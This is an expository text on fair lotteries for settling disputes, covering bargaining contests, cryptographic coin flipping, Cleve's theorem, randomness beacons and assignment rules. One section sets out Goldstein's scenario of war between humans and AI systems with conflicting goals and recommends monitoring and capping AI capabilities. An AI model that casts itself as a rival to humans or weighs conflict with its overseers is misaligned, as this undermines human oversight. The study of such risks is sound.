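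The rivals could also keep their opinions and replace the fight with a much less destructive contest that both accept as a fair sample of it, such as a battle between a few ships or drones, with the stake going to the winner. Suppose each side would lose 0.02 by holding the contest. A still thinks it has a 0.8 chance of winning, so the contest is worth 0.78 to it, compared with 0.6 from the fight. B thinks it has a 0.7 chance and expects 0.68, compared with 0.5. Both prefer the contest, even though no draw could satisfy both, because the odds in a draw must add up to 1, while the rivals' estimates of their chances in a contest can add up to more. At least one of them is too optimistic, but both still avoid the larger losses of a fight. The contest doesn't have to be a perfect sample. A would accept it even if it thought its chance there was only 0.63, and B would at 0.53.

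Losing a contest, unlike losing a coin toss, can also give the loser evidence about who would win a fight. If B was confident because it thought its drones were better, and they are shot down in the contest, it has less reason to start the larger fight. But if B blames the loss on bad luck, it still values a fight at 0.5.

Choosing the contest is difficult because each side will push for the kind it does best. A side that relies on numbers or endurance, for example, won't accept a short battle between a few machines. To keep the contest cheap, the rules also have to limit what each side can spend. Otherwise, both will spend heavily to win. In the model that Kimbrough and colleagues used, two equally strong players competing for a stake of 100 would each spend 25.

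Rivals can also make the terms depend on a fact that will come out later. Suppose A and B disagree only about whether A's new missiles work. Both think A would win 90 per cent of the time if they do and 20 per cent if they don't. A thinks there are six chances in seven that they work, so it puts its chance of victory at 0.8. B thinks there is one chance in seven, so it puts its own chance of victory at 0.7. They could agree to test the missiles in front of observers and then hold a draw, giving A a 90 per cent chance if the missiles work and 20 per cent if they fail. Before the test, A puts its chance of winning the draw at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.7, so both prefer the draw to fighting. A longer agreement could use a series of such tests, moving the odds each time towards whichever side had predicted events better.

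This has the usual problems of a bet. A could rig the test, or B could sabotage it. B should also wonder why A, which built the missiles, is so keen to test them. If B concludes that A knows they work, it may refuse the bet. But B should then also lower its estimate of its chances in a war, which makes it easier for the two sides to agree on an ordinary draw. Finally, the side that does badly in the test has to accept worse odds before the draw.

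### Estimating the strength of AI systems

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies Fearon's theory to a possible conflict between humans and AI systems with roughly human abilities and conflicting goals. He argues that the two sides would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win. Nobody knows how to turn an AI system's benchmark scores into a chance of victory, and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. The two sides might fight over information or control of computer networks instead of territory, and weapons that work on people, such as biological ones, might do nothing to machines. People also have little insight into how AI systems reach their goals, and the systems can behave unpredictably in conditions unlike those of their tests.

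The two sides could still agree to a lottery if they were equally unsure and arrived at similar odds. But Goldstein expects their estimates to differ, because AI systems and humans may analyse the same evidence differently, and because many people may assume that AI systems will always be docile and so put the human chance of victory at 1. If the AI side put its own chance at 0.5, the excess optimism would be 0.5, and no odds would be acceptable to both sides unless their combined cost of fighting was at least half the value of the stake. He also thinks bluffing would be more effective than usual, since neither side could easily check the other's claims.

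All the remedies are harder to apply in these conditions. A simulation is least reliable where a system behaves differently outside its tests. With no past war for comparison, neither side could easily judge whether a small contest was a fair sample of a large one. Goldstein recommends that people invest more in monitoring AI capabilities and design AI systems to analyse information in ways similar to humans. He also recommends capping improvements in those capabilities, because he expects them to keep growing, sometimes in sudden jumps. Without a cap, odds that both sides had accepted could soon be out of date.

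## Flipping a fair coin between two parties who distrust each other

Once two rivals have agreed on odds, they need a draw that neither can rig. Two governments could send officials to watch a coin land in a neutral city. Parties that only exchange messages can't do this, and neither will trust the other to toss a coin and report the result. *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum 1981) gave this problem its standard form. In it, Alice and Bob have just divorced, live in different cities, and want to decide over the telephone who gets the car. Bob doesn't want to call heads and then have to take Alice's word that he lost.

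### Commit and reveal

Blum's solution is a form of commit and reveal, in which a party fixes a hidden value and opens it later. With A and B in place of the couple, and a bit (a 0 or a 1) as the hidden value, it goes as follows:

1. A picks a bit at random and sends B a commitment, a coded message that fixes the bit without revealing it.
2. B picks a bit at random and announces it.
3. A opens the commitment by revealing its bit, along with whatever B needs to check it against the coded message.
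4. They add the two bits. A wins if the sum is even, and B wins if it is odd.

If A commits to 1 and B announces 0, the sum is 1 and B wins. Each party needs to trust only its own randomness. If B chooses its bit by tossing a coin in private, the sum will be even half the time whatever A chose, and A can protect itself in the same way.

The commitment has to be hiding, meaning that B can't work out the bit from the coded message, because otherwise B would announce whichever bit made the sum odd. It also has to be binding, meaning that A can't open the same message as either bit, because otherwise A would wait for B's bit and then open a matching one. Small flaws in these properties give a cheat only a small advantage. If B can guess the hidden bit 51 per cent of the time, B can win 51 per cent of the flips. The bias of a flip is how far a cheat can move the chance of a result away from the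 agreed odds, which here is one percentage point. *Statistically-Secure Bit Commitment and Coin Flipping Protocols Based on Quantum Hardware Assumptions* (2026) gives a general bound, in which the bias is at most half the larger of the commitment's hiding and binding errors.

Blum's commitment uses arithmetic with remainders. B multiplies two secret primes, each of which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and sends A the product. Say it is 21, which is 3 times 7. A picks a number, say 5, and sends B the remainder when its square is divided by 21, which is 4. The only numbers below 21 whose squares leave that remainder are 2, 5, 16 and 19. The Jacobi symbol, which is simple to calculate, is +1 for 5 and 16 and −1 for 2 and 19. B can't tell which of the four A picked, so it can only guess the symbol. A then reveals the 5, and both can see whether B guessed right.

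To cheat, A would have to reveal 2 or 19 instead of 5. But anyone who knows both 5 and 2 can find the factors of 21, because 5 − 2 is 3 and 5 + 2 is 7. In general, anyone who knows two such numbers with different symbols can factor the product, so A can cheat only if it can factor the product. Factoring 21 is easy, but Blum used a 160-digit number, which he thought a thousand of the best computers of the time couldn't factor in five years. Computers have since factored numbers of that size, so a modern version would need larger ones. B could also cheat, by choosing primes for which all four numbers have the same symbol, so Blum had A first test the product with 80 random challenges.

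Today the parties would more likely use a hash function, which turns any text into a short string from which nobody knows how to recover the text. A writes its bit followed by a long random number and sends B the hash of both together. Without the random number, B could hash a 0 and a 1 and see which matched. The hash has to hide the bit only until A reveals it, perhaps a few minutes later. *A proposal for founding mistrustful quantum cryptography on coin tossing* therefore suggests that a commitment both parties trust only temporarily may be enough.

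The same method works for unequal odds. For a 60 to 40 draw, the parties use digits from 0 to 9 instead of bits and look at the last digit of the sum. A wins if that digit is between 0 and 5, and B wins if it is between 6 and 9. If A commits to 7 and B announces 5, the sum is 12, the last digit is 2, and A wins. All ten final digits are equally likely if either party chooses at random, so each can still protect itself by doing so. For a 64 per cent chance, they would use numbers from 0 to 99.

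### The party that knows first

After B announces its bit, only A knows both bits. If A has lost, it can hang up without opening the commitment and claim that the telephone line failed.

If A hangs up after losing the first flip and the two start again, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 75 per cent. A could also keep hanging up until it won. If they go back to fighting instead, A still gains. Suppose the stake is worth 100 and a fight is worth 30 to each side. A gets 100 half the time and 30 the other half, so the flip is worth 65 to A. It is worth 15 to B, which would have got 30 by fighting at the start.

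Blum relied on a court to stop either party from backing out of a result it dislikes. The parties sign their messages, and if A dislikes the result and falsely claims that B never sent a bit, a judge can make A finish. The judge can also deal with B if it hears the result and falsely claims that A never opened the commitment, but rival governments have no judge who can do this.

Cryptographers have therefore looked for protocols in which the honest party always gets a result, even if the other quits. In a single flip, B could toss its own coin whenever A quit, but A could still win 75 per cent of the time by quitting whenever it lost. The parties can reduce this advantage by making many flips and letting the majority decide. If A quits, B fills in the missing flips with its own coin. With 101 flips, quitting at the first lost flip raises A's chance of winning by only about four percentage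 points, because one flip rarely decides the majority. Halving this bias takes four times as many flips.

### Cleve's theorem

*Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) proves that no protocol of this kind can eliminate bias. If the parties exchange messages in r rounds, at least one of them can bias the result by an amount of order 1/r just by quitting at the right moment.

The proof uses each party's fallback, the bit it would settle on if the other quit at that moment. Before the parties have exchanged any messages, their fallbacks are independent. If both are fair coins, they match half the time. By the end of an honest flip, they always match. The chance of a match must therefore rise from 50 to 100 per cent over about 2r messages, so at least one message must raise it by about 1/(4r) or more.

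Suppose A is due to send that message and wants the result to be 0. A first checks its own fallback. If it is 0, A sends the message, which makes B's fallback more likely to be 0, and then quits. If it is 1, A quits without sending the message, which would have made B's fallback more likely to be 1. A can aim for 1 in the same way. The average bias from the two attacks is half the amount by which the message raises the chance that the two fallbacks match, so at least one attack gives a bias at least that large.

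For parties that always agree on the result when both are honest, Cleve's formula gives a bias of at least 1/(8r + 2) over r rounds, or about an eighth of a percentage point with 100 rounds. Stronger encryption doesn't help, because the cheating party follows the rules until it quits and doesn't break any codes.

For more than twenty years, nobody knew whether an r-round protocol could get the bias down to order 1/r. Moran, Naor and Segev (2009) presented one that does in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*. It hides when the result appears. In each round, A learns a bit and then B learns a bit. Before a secret round, these bits are random and independent. From that round on, both parties receive the real result. If one party quits, the other uses the last bit it learned.

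In this five-round example, the result first appears in round 3. A 0 means A wins, and a 1 means B wins.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit that A learns | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bit that B learns | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If A quits in round 3 on seeing the 1, B has to use its bit from round 2, and A wins. But A also saw a 1 in round 2, when the bit was unrelated to the result. If A had quit then, B would have used its bit from round 1, and A would have lost. Quitting after round 3 is useless because B already has the result. A therefore gains only by quitting in the right round. It has at most a 1/r chance of doing so, and even then it only replaces a loss with a fair coin flip, so the bias is at most 1/(2r). Moran and colleagues then halved this bias by also randomising which party learns the result first, bringing it to about twice Cleve's minimum.

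The parties can generate these bits themselves, without a third party. In a preliminary joint computation, each receives one half of every bit, and the halves look random until the parties exchange them round by round. Quitting during this preparation gains nothing, because neither party has learned anything. The computation is slow, however, and Moran and colleagues left a practical version as an open problem. The protocol also works for unequal odds.

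With 100 rounds, the remaining bias is about a quarter of a percentage point. On a stake worth 100, that comes to about 0.25, while each side saves 20 by not fighting, so rivals who understood the arithmetic could reasonably ignore the bias.

### Making the quitter lose

Rivals for a single stake can also avoid the problem with a much simpler rule that whoever quits loses. *A Complete Characterization of Game-Theoretically Fair, Multi-Party Coin Toss* (Wu, Asharov and Shi, 2022) uses this rule in its account of Blum's protocol. If either party stops or fails to open its commitment properly, the other wins. A party that has seen it lost therefore gains nothing by quitting, and one that doesn't know the result yet would give up its chance of winning.

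Cleve's theorem still holds under this rule, since A can make B win by quitting at any time. But A has no reason to quit, because it wants the stake. A flip is strong if neither party can bias it in either direction, and weak if neither party can bias it in its own favour. *Protocols for Quantum Weak Coin Flipping* (2024) explains that strong flipping is for parties that don't know each other's preferences, and weak flipping is for parties that know they want opposite results. Two claimants to a temple need only a weak flip, and Blum's protocol gives them one as long as the commitment is secure.

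The rule depends on knowing who quit. On a private line, B could ignore A's message and claim that A never sent it. Moran and colleagues wanted more than Blum's protocol offers, partly because a cheat might control the channel and block the other side's messages. Wu and colleagues have the parties post everything on a public bulletin board, such as a blockchain, so that anyone can see who missed a deadline. B could still try to keep A from posting until the deadline passed, but a deadline of a week instead of a minute makes this harder. Accidental failures matter less, because if A fails to post 2 per cent of the time by accident, its chance of winning falls only from 50 to 49 per cent.

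A party that is about to lose may also prefer to quit, so that it can tell its own public it lost the stake because of a technical fault. The rules still count quitting as a loss, but the excuse might help it reopen the dispute.

### More than two parties

The rule against quitting works because nobody on A's side wants B to win. With more parties, some may be willing to lose on purpose if others pay them.

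Suppose two parties want A to have the stake and two want B to have it, and each gets 1 if its side wins. Each side has one representative. The two flip a coin by Blum's method, and if one quits, its side loses. This is safe if only two of the four parties conspire. Conspirators on the same side control only one representative, who can't improve that side's chances, while conspirators on opposite sides get a total of 1 whoever wins, so they gain nothing by rigging the flip.

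But suppose both of A's supporters conspire with the representative of B's side. If the representative quits on purpose, A's supporters get 1 each, so the three conspirators get 2 in total, compared with an average of 1.5 from an honest flip. A's supporters can pay the representative out of the gain, while B's other supporter loses any chance of winning.

Chung, Guo and colleagues (2018) define fairness in several ways in *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss*. The definitions are equivalent for two parties but differ for three or more. The weakest requires only that no group can make every member better off by cheating. A flip between two representatives always meets it, since a representative who helps the other side win is worse off. A stronger definition allows for payments within the group and requires that no group can raise its members' total payoff by cheating.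 Chung and colleagues found that if all but one of the parties may conspire, this stronger definition can be met only when all but one want the same result.

Wu and colleagues then worked out exactly how large a group a protocol can withstand under the stronger definition. Their formula gives, for example:

| Parties that want one result | Parties that want the other | Largest group of cheats a fair protocol can withstand |
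|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 of 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 of 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 of 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 of 7 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 of 14 |

A coin flip can therefore often, but not always, stay fair when most of the parties are dishonest. Protecting each honest party from harm is much harder. Wu and colleagues found that this is impossible once more than half the parties conspire, except when all but one want the same result.

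Wu and colleagues cite a result that when several claimants each want the stake for themselves, a fair draw is possible however many of them conspire. A knockout tournament of two-party flips shows why. With four claimants, an honest one wins each match at least half the time, so it gets the stake at least a quarter of the time even if the other three work together. However, Thyagarajan, Wu and Soni (2024) found that a draw with many outcomes can be unfair even when every two-way flip in it is fair, although they also gave fair protocols for draws with any odds. In *Game-Theoretically Fair Coin Toss with Arbitrary Preferences*, Zhang and Wu (2025) let each party value the outcomes however it likes, so that an ally, for instance, might care only slightly who wins. They showed that a fair flip can still withstand a group containing most of the parties.

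If most of the parties are honest, even strong flipping is possible. Two rivals could therefore add a neutral third party to the protocol. They would only have to believe that no two of the three were conspiring, whereas they would have to trust an ordinary referee to make the draw. They could also use a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes random numbers at fixed times.

### Quantum messages and the speed of light

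Blum's commitment is secure only if A can't factor a large number. Against a party with unlimited computing power, no exchange of ordinary messages can produce even a weak flip. Miller (2019), in *The Impossibility of Efficient Quantum Weak Coin-Flipping*, notes that one of the two parties can always force its own win in any such protocol. Physicists have looked for protocols whose security depends on the laws of physics instead of limits on computing power.

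The two parties can exchange quantum systems instead of ordinary bits, but this still doesn't make strong flipping possible. As *Quantum protocols for Rabin oblivious transfer* (2025) explains, the physicist Kitaev proved that A's best chance of forcing a given result, multiplied by B's best chance of forcing the same result, is at least a half. At least one of them can therefore force it about 71 per cent of the time. If A could force it only 60 per cent of the time, B could do so at least 83 per cent of the time.

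In 2007 Mochon proved that quantum protocols for weak coin flipping can bring the bias as close to zero as one likes. His proof didn't give an explicit protocol, and the known protocols needed an enormous number of messages. Miller showed that any such protocol needs a number of rounds that grows at least exponentially with 1/√ε, where ε is the bias. Making the bias a hundred times smaller multiplies the exponent in that bound by ten.

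Penalties for cheating help. In ordinary weak flipping, a party that catches the other cheating claims the win, so a cheater does no worse than an honest loser. In *Cheat-Penalised Quantum Weak Coin-Flipping*, Arora, Miller and colleagues (2025) made a caught cheater lose something extra. With a penalty worth a hundredth of the prize, they found a protocol with a bias of one in a hundred million that needs 24 qubits, the quantum version of bits, and 10¹⁶ messages. Any protocol without a penalty would need more messages for so small a bias, but even at a billion messages a second, this one would take almost four months. With a penalty equal to the prize, they cut the number of messages to 25,180, but the bias rose to nine percentage points. For now, flipping a coin over the telephone with a hash function is much more practical.

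A simpler method relies on the limit set by the speed of light. Kent described such a protocol in *Coin Tossing is Strictly Weaker Than Bit Commitment*, and *Quantum And Relativistic Protocols For Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2009) sets out the steps. Each party places an agent at each of two distant sites. At an agreed moment, A's agent at the first site hands a random bit to B's agent there, while B's agent at the second site hands a random bit to A's agent there. The sum of the two bits decides the outcome, as before. Neither party can make its bit depend on the other's, because no signal can travel between the sites in time.

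Cleve's argument doesn't apply here, since neither party sees the other's bit before it has to send its own. If B's agent sends nothing, A can use its own bit as the result, which is still a fair coin. The protocol has zero bias and needs no quantum equipment, but it does need accurate clocks, agents that each party trusts, and a long distance between the sites. *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* (2024) describes a related commitment protocol that would keep a bit secret for about 15 milliseconds with agents in Geneva and Singapore. Two governments could probably arrange this if they distrusted every cryptographic code.

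### Handing over the stake

Suppose A and B flip for a temple where A's soldiers are stationed, and B wins. B now has a record of the flip that anyone can check, so A can't plausibly claim that B rigged it. If A's soldiers stay, outsiders who want the agreement kept will know who broke it. But the soldiers are still in the temple, and A can do better by fighting than by leaving.

The rule that a quitter loses doesn't change this, because it only settles who is entitled to the stake. For money or digital property, the parties could lock up the stake or a deposit before the flip and have a program pay it out according to the result, but with a temple, A still has to order its soldiers to leave.

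## Public draws and how they are checked

Two rivals can agree to use a number that someone else will publish, such as the result of a televised lottery or the output of a public randomness beacon, instead of flipping a coin between themselves. Neither rival can spoil the draw by quitting, because the number will be published whatever they do. But they have to trust whoever produces it.

### Fixing the rule in advance

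NIST, the United States standards agency, runs a beacon that publishes a new number every minute. Its guide for users, by Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues (2019), *A Reference for Randomness Beacons*, advises them to specify everything about a draw before the number appears. If A is to have a 60 per cent chance of getting the stake, the two sides would:

1. Write down how a number picks a winner. They could go by its last digit, as in a private flip at the same odds. Without a written rule, the loser could claim that low numbers were meant to favour B.
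2. Name the beacon and the exact minute. If B could choose among ten different minutes afterwards, it would find one that made it the winner more than 99 per cent of the time.
3. Say what happens if no number appears at that minute. Otherwise they would have to negotiate again after a breakdown, which one of them might have caused.
4. Sign the agreement and publish it, or a hash of it, before that minute. Neither side can then produce a different version later.
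5. Wait for the number and apply the rule, which anyone else can do too.

The beacon's numbers don't divide into ten exactly equal groups, so some last digits are slightly more likely than others. For numbers about 150 digits long, the difference is far too small to matter.

### Two draws that went wrong

On 1 December 1969, American officials drew capsules, each containing one of 366 birth dates, from a glass bowl to decide the order in which they would call up young men during the Vietnam War. According to an account quoted in Fienberg's *Randomization and Social Affairs* (1971), officials had filled the capsules month by month and pushed each new month into a box with the earlier ones, so they mixed January's capsules with the others 11 times and December's only once. They then poured the capsules into the bowl without stirring them, and the people drawing mostly took capsules from the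 top.

In a fair draw, the average position for a date would be 183.5, but January dates averaged 201.2 and December dates 121.5, according to figures reproduced in *How Does a Statistician Raise an Army?* (Johnson, Dawes and Conley, 2019). Of the 183 dates drawn first, 109 fell in the second half of the year and 74 in the first, by Starr's count in *Nonrandom Risk* (1997). Officials could have foreseen the problem from a 1940 draft lottery with 9,000 numbers. They had poured the capsules into the bowl in lots of about a hundred, and no number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws.

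Nobody seems to have meant to favour January. The officer in charge didn't know which end of the box he had poured from, so he couldn't have predicted whether the late dates would end up at the top or the bottom. Two rivals who knew no more than he did would each have had a fair chance before the draw. But someone who had watched the pouring closely might have had an advantage, and the loser would have had a good excuse to reject the result.

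The statistician John Tukey helped repair the lottery for 1970. Officials used random tables to set the order in which they loaded the capsules, put dates in one drum and numbers in another, and turned both drums for an hour before drawing. Starr found no sign of bias in the results. Tukey also wrote that a single result can't show whether a draw was random, and that one has to know the process. Knowing the process matters even more for a settlement lottery. The 1969 draw put 366 dates in order, so statisticians could find the pattern within weeks, but a draw between two claimants produces only one winner, and the result looks the same whether or not someone rigged it.

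Eddie Tipton rigged American lotteries while he was security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which supplied several states with the computers that picked winning numbers. The Gazette (2017), an Iowa newspaper, reported that he installed code that let him predict those numbers. He admitted doing this so that accomplices could claim jackpots in Colorado, Oklahoma, Wisconsin and Kansas. The newspaper dated the Colorado prize to 2005, but the scheme was exposed only after someone made a mysterious attempt to claim a 2010 Hot Lotto jackpot of more than $14 million in Iowa.

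Prosecutors said Tipton's program in the Hot Lotto case deleted itself. They first convicted him on circumstantial evidence, including a blurred video of a man buying the ticket, and his lawyer said nothing showed he had altered the computers. Investigators later recovered a number generator used in Wisconsin, according to ABA Journal. Iowa's Supreme Court overturned the first conviction in June 2017 (Hanson, 2017, *Court says verdict in Iowa lottery rigging case was flawed*). Tipton had already agreed to plead guilty by then, and a judge sentenced him that August to up to 25 years in prison.

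### A beacon with one operator

The NIST beacon has some protection against fraud of this kind. It combines at least two separate random number generators, according to NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, so a fault in one needn't spoil the result. NIST signs each number and attaches a hash of the previous one. If it changed an old number, anyone could see that the later hashes no longer matched. The service is still labeled a beta version and a work in progress.

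These checks protect numbers that are already public, but they are much weaker protection against a dishonest operator. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) points out that whoever owns or breaks into the machine can influence or predict future numbers. To make A win a 50-50 toss, an operator could generate numbers in secret and publish the first one that favoured A, which would take two tries on average. The signature would be valid and the number would look random. Kelsey and colleagues suggest that beacons insert outside values that nobody can foresee, which limits how far ahead an operator can calculate.

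Both rivals therefore have to trust NIST's staff and its security. Two American companies might be happy to do that, but in a dispute with Thailand, Cambodia could reasonably object that NIST belongs to the US government, which is Thailand's ally.

### A beacon with many operators

drand is a beacon that no single operator controls. A group called the League of Entropy runs it, and drand's *Join us as a partner!* page puts the membership at 15 independent organisations. They include the internet company Cloudflare and the Ethereum Foundation, and their quicknet service publishes a number every three seconds, according to future-drand, a software project that uses it.

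drand's *Concepts* explains how the operators make each number. Each holds a share of a secret key that nobody ever sees whole. In every round, each operator uses its share to produce part of a digital signature. Once enough parts are available, always from more than half of the operators, anyone can combine them into the full signature, and a hash of that signature is the random number. Each round has only one valid signature, so the operators can't choose among several numbers.

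If each of the 15 organisations runs one server, at least eight servers must contribute to each random number. A cheat who controls seven learns nothing about future numbers, but with eight can calculate them all. Even then, according to drand's *Security Model*, the cheat can't change them.

Knowing the numbers may be enough to win, though. If A knows every future drand number, it can propose a date on which it will win, or find reasons not to sign until B suggests one. To prevent this, the rivals can add their own numbers to drand's. Each commits to a hidden number when they sign, both reveal their numbers before the chosen round, and the sum of the three numbers decides the winner. A doesn't know B's number when it signs, so it can't tell which dates are good for it. If B reveals its number first, A may learn that it will lose, but if it then refuses to reveal its own, it still loses under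 the rule against quitting.

An attacker can also interrupt drand by knocking enough servers offline. If it disables almost half of them and controls one of the rest, it may be able to see a number before anyone else and withhold it. If the rivals had agreed to use the next round whenever one failed to appear, A could block a number it disliked and get another chance. They should instead agree to wait for the original round, however late, because a delay doesn't change its number.

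The operators can replace their key shares without changing the beacon's public key. Each replacement makes previously stolen shares useless, so a thief would have to collect enough shares before the next one. The League of Entropy planned to replace its shares in every quarter of 2026.

### Withholding the last contribution

Ethereum, a large blockchain, produces its own random numbers by a method called RANDAO. The blockchain divides time into 12-second slots and picks a participant to propose a block of transactions in each. Every block mixes another value into the random number. The proposer can't choose that value, because it depends on the proposer's private key, but the proposer can withhold the block.

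After every 32 slots, Ethereum uses the result to pick future proposers. Someone who controls the last two slots can work out four possible results, as *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (2024) explains, by publishing both blocks, neither, or just one of them. Each further slot doubles the number of results to choose from. If two rivals used RANDAO for a fair coin toss, a cheat would win whenever at least one of those results favoured it:

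| Final slots the cheat controls | Results it can choose from | Chance of winning a fair toss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 75% |
| 2 | 4 | 94% |
| 3 | 8 | 99.6% |

A proposer who withholds a block gives up the reward for it. Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026), in *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, calculated that extra penalties for missing the final slots could make honesty the proposer's best strategy. But these penalties are meant to outweigh what a proposer could earn from manipulating the blockchain, and a temple or province at stake in a draw may be worth much more.

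*Tyche* (2024) notes that the prize in a blockchain lottery could be worth orders of magnitude more than the reward for a block, so rich players might bribe the people who produce the randomness. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) describes contracts that would pay these bribes. In a toss between two governments, the last block proposer could choose between two possible results. Half the time these would favour different sides, and the proposer could sell the stake to the higher bidder. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) uses drand for audits and rejects RANDAO because the last proposers can bias it.

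### Making the result slow to compute

Withholding helps a cheat only if the cheat learns the result in time. A verifiable delay function prevents this with a calculation that takes a long time even with many computers, because each step needs the answer to the one before. But anyone can check the final answer quickly. One common design repeatedly squares a number, keeping only the remainder after each division by a large number whose factors nobody knows.

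The rivals could put the RANDAO number through a calculation that takes an hour and use the result for the toss. The last proposer has 12 seconds to publish or withhold, and can't know by then which choice would help. To cheat, the proposer would need a computer 300 times faster than the rivals expected, or 7,200 times faster if the calculation ran for a day. Governments that have disputed a temple for decades can wait that long, although a blockchain can't because it needs new numbers every few minutes.

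No particular person has to be honest, as long as somebody finishes the calculation and publishes the answer. But if the design relies on secret factors, nobody must have kept them, since they would provide a shortcut through the calculation. The rivals also need a backup that is just as safe. *RANDAO-based RNG* (2024) describes a plan for Ethereum to use special machines for the delay and return to ordinary RANDAO if the machines were unavailable. An attacker who could disable the machines could then profit from withholding again.

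### Whether rigging the draw would pay

*Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons* (2026) argues that cryptographic security isn't enough for beacons with delay functions, because real attackers weigh costs against gains. The same reasoning applies to any draw for a very large stake. A government that valued the stake at 10 billion dollars could gain 5 billion on average by fixing a fair toss, and 100 million by moving the odds one percentage point. Tipton risked prison for much less, with the Colorado prize at about 570,000 dollars.

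A government can also do things that Tipton couldn't, such as sending spies to steal keys or ordering companies on its territory to hand them over and keep quiet. So the fact that nobody is known to have rigged a beacon for an ordinary lottery is only weak evidence that one would be safe when the stake is a province. But a government caught rigging a draw would probably lose the settlement and might have to fight anyway, with less sympathy from other countries.

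For a stake this large, neither a single operator nor RANDAO without a delay seems safe enough, because corrupting one person or machine could decide the result. Corrupting eight organisations is much harder, and if the rivals also add their own numbers, knowing drand's number in advance isn't enough to win.

### Combining several sources

Rivals can use a public draw even if they don't trust the same source. Bennett and Smolin (2018), in *Trust Enhancement by Multiple Random Beacons*, proposed combining the outputs of several beacons, much as the two sides combine their bits in a private flip. The result is random if at least one beacon is honest. Thailand and Cambodia could therefore each name a beacon, and neither would need to trust the other's choice. Tukey had also recommended combining two separate draws for the draft.

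This fails if a dishonest beacon operator can see the other numbers before publishing, because the operator can then pick a number that gives the total they want. To prevent this, Bennett and Smolin relied on distance and the speed of light, as Kent did for a private flip. Kelsey and colleagues use commitments instead. Each beacon publishes its number with a hash of a random value that it will reveal a minute later, so its operator has fixed that value before seeing the other beacons' values.

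A dishonest operator could still wait for the other values and then withhold its own. Kelsey and colleagues have users abandon the attempt if any value is missing. If the rivals then tried again, an operator that favoured A could cancel a draw that A was about to lose and give A a second chance, just as A could by hanging up on a private flip. A delay function helps here too, as *An authentication protocol based on chaos and zero knowledge proof* (2020) notes, because it can slow down the combination of the values. The operator would have to publish or withhold its value before knowing who would win.

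The University of Colorado's beacon, CURBy, already combines two sources. It records and fixes data from a quantum experiment, then processes them using a number that drand publishes afterwards. *Certified Randomness with Optimal Rate* (2026) points out that the quantum source relies on the assumption that separated parts of the equipment can't communicate during the measurements. CURBy produced a number in 99.7 per cent of attempts during its first 40 days, according to Quantum Computing Report. If three independent beacons each failed 0.3 per cent of the time, about one draw in 110 would be missing a number. The rivals could agree beforehand to combine whichever numbers appeared and put them through a delay function, so that nobody could profit from causing a failure.

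## Sharing out several indivisible goods among many claimants

Some disputes involve several claimants and several things that nobody wants to split. When a state breaks up, its successors may all want the same port and the same mine. If they hold a separate draw for each item, one of them might win everything, or two might each win the item the other wanted more. Economists have studied better methods, mainly for allocating things such as school places, offices and student rooms, which people usually can't buy from each other. In the simplest version, each claimant gets one item and only has to rank the items from best to worst.

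### Drawing an order or eating shares

The most common method is random serial dictatorship, also known as random priority. The claimants draw an order at random, and each in turn takes the best item left. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001), in *A new solution to the random assignment problem*, showed that this can waste some of the value even though nobody fights. Aziz (2016), in *A Comment on the Averseness of Random Serial Dictatorship to Stochastic Dominance*, reproduces their example, which has four claimants and four items. With names for the items, the rankings are:

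- A and B: port, mine, forest, pasture.
- C and D: mine, port, pasture, forest.

The first two claimants in the order always take the port and the mine. If A and B come first, whichever goes second settles for the mine. The chance that B goes first and A second is 1 in 12, so A gets the mine with that probability and the port with probability 5/12. In the same way, C sometimes gets the port, although C and D both prefer the mine.

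Bogomolnaia and Moulin proposed a different method, the probabilistic serial rule, which treats each item as a cake. All the claimants start eating at once and at the same speed, each from its favourite item that still has some left, and each stops after eating one item's worth. The share of an item that a claimant has eaten is its chance of getting that item. In the example, A and B eat half the port each while C and D eat half the mine each. A and B then move on to the forest, and C and D to the pasture.

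| | Port | Mine | Forest | Pasture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, random order | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| A and B, eating | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| C and D, random order | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 |
| C and D, eating | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Eating is better for all four. It replaces A's 1/12 chance of the mine under the random order with an additional 1/12 chance of the port, and its 1/12 chance of the pasture with an additional 1/12 chance of the forest. A gains from both changes, however slightly it prefers the port to the mine and the forest to the pasture. If A values the port at 100, the mine at 60, the forest at 20 and the pasture at nothing, the random order is worth 55 to it and eating is worth 60.

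The random order loses this value even though, after the draw, no two claimants would both want to swap. If A takes the port and B the mine, B would like the port, but A won't give it up. B and C would both gain by trading B's chance of getting the mine for C's chance of getting the port, but those outcomes occur under different orders, so they can trade only before the draw. Bogomolnaia and Moulin call a set of chances ordinally efficient if no other set is better for some claimants and at least as good for the rest, judged by their rankings alone. They proved that eating always produces such a set.

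### Honesty and envy

The eating rule has a weakness of its own, which shows up in a smaller example. Suppose A ranks the port first, then the mine, then the forest. B ranks the mine first, then the port, then the forest. C ranks the mine first, then the forest, then the port. Each values its first choice at 100, its second at 90 and its third at nothing. Eating gives them these chances:

| | Port | Mine | Forest |
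|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| C | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

This is worth 75 to A. But A can do better by pretending to want the mine most. It then eats a third of the mine before B and C can finish it and still gets half the port afterwards, for a total value of 80. The lie leaves C worse off, because C's chance of the mine falls from a half to a third.

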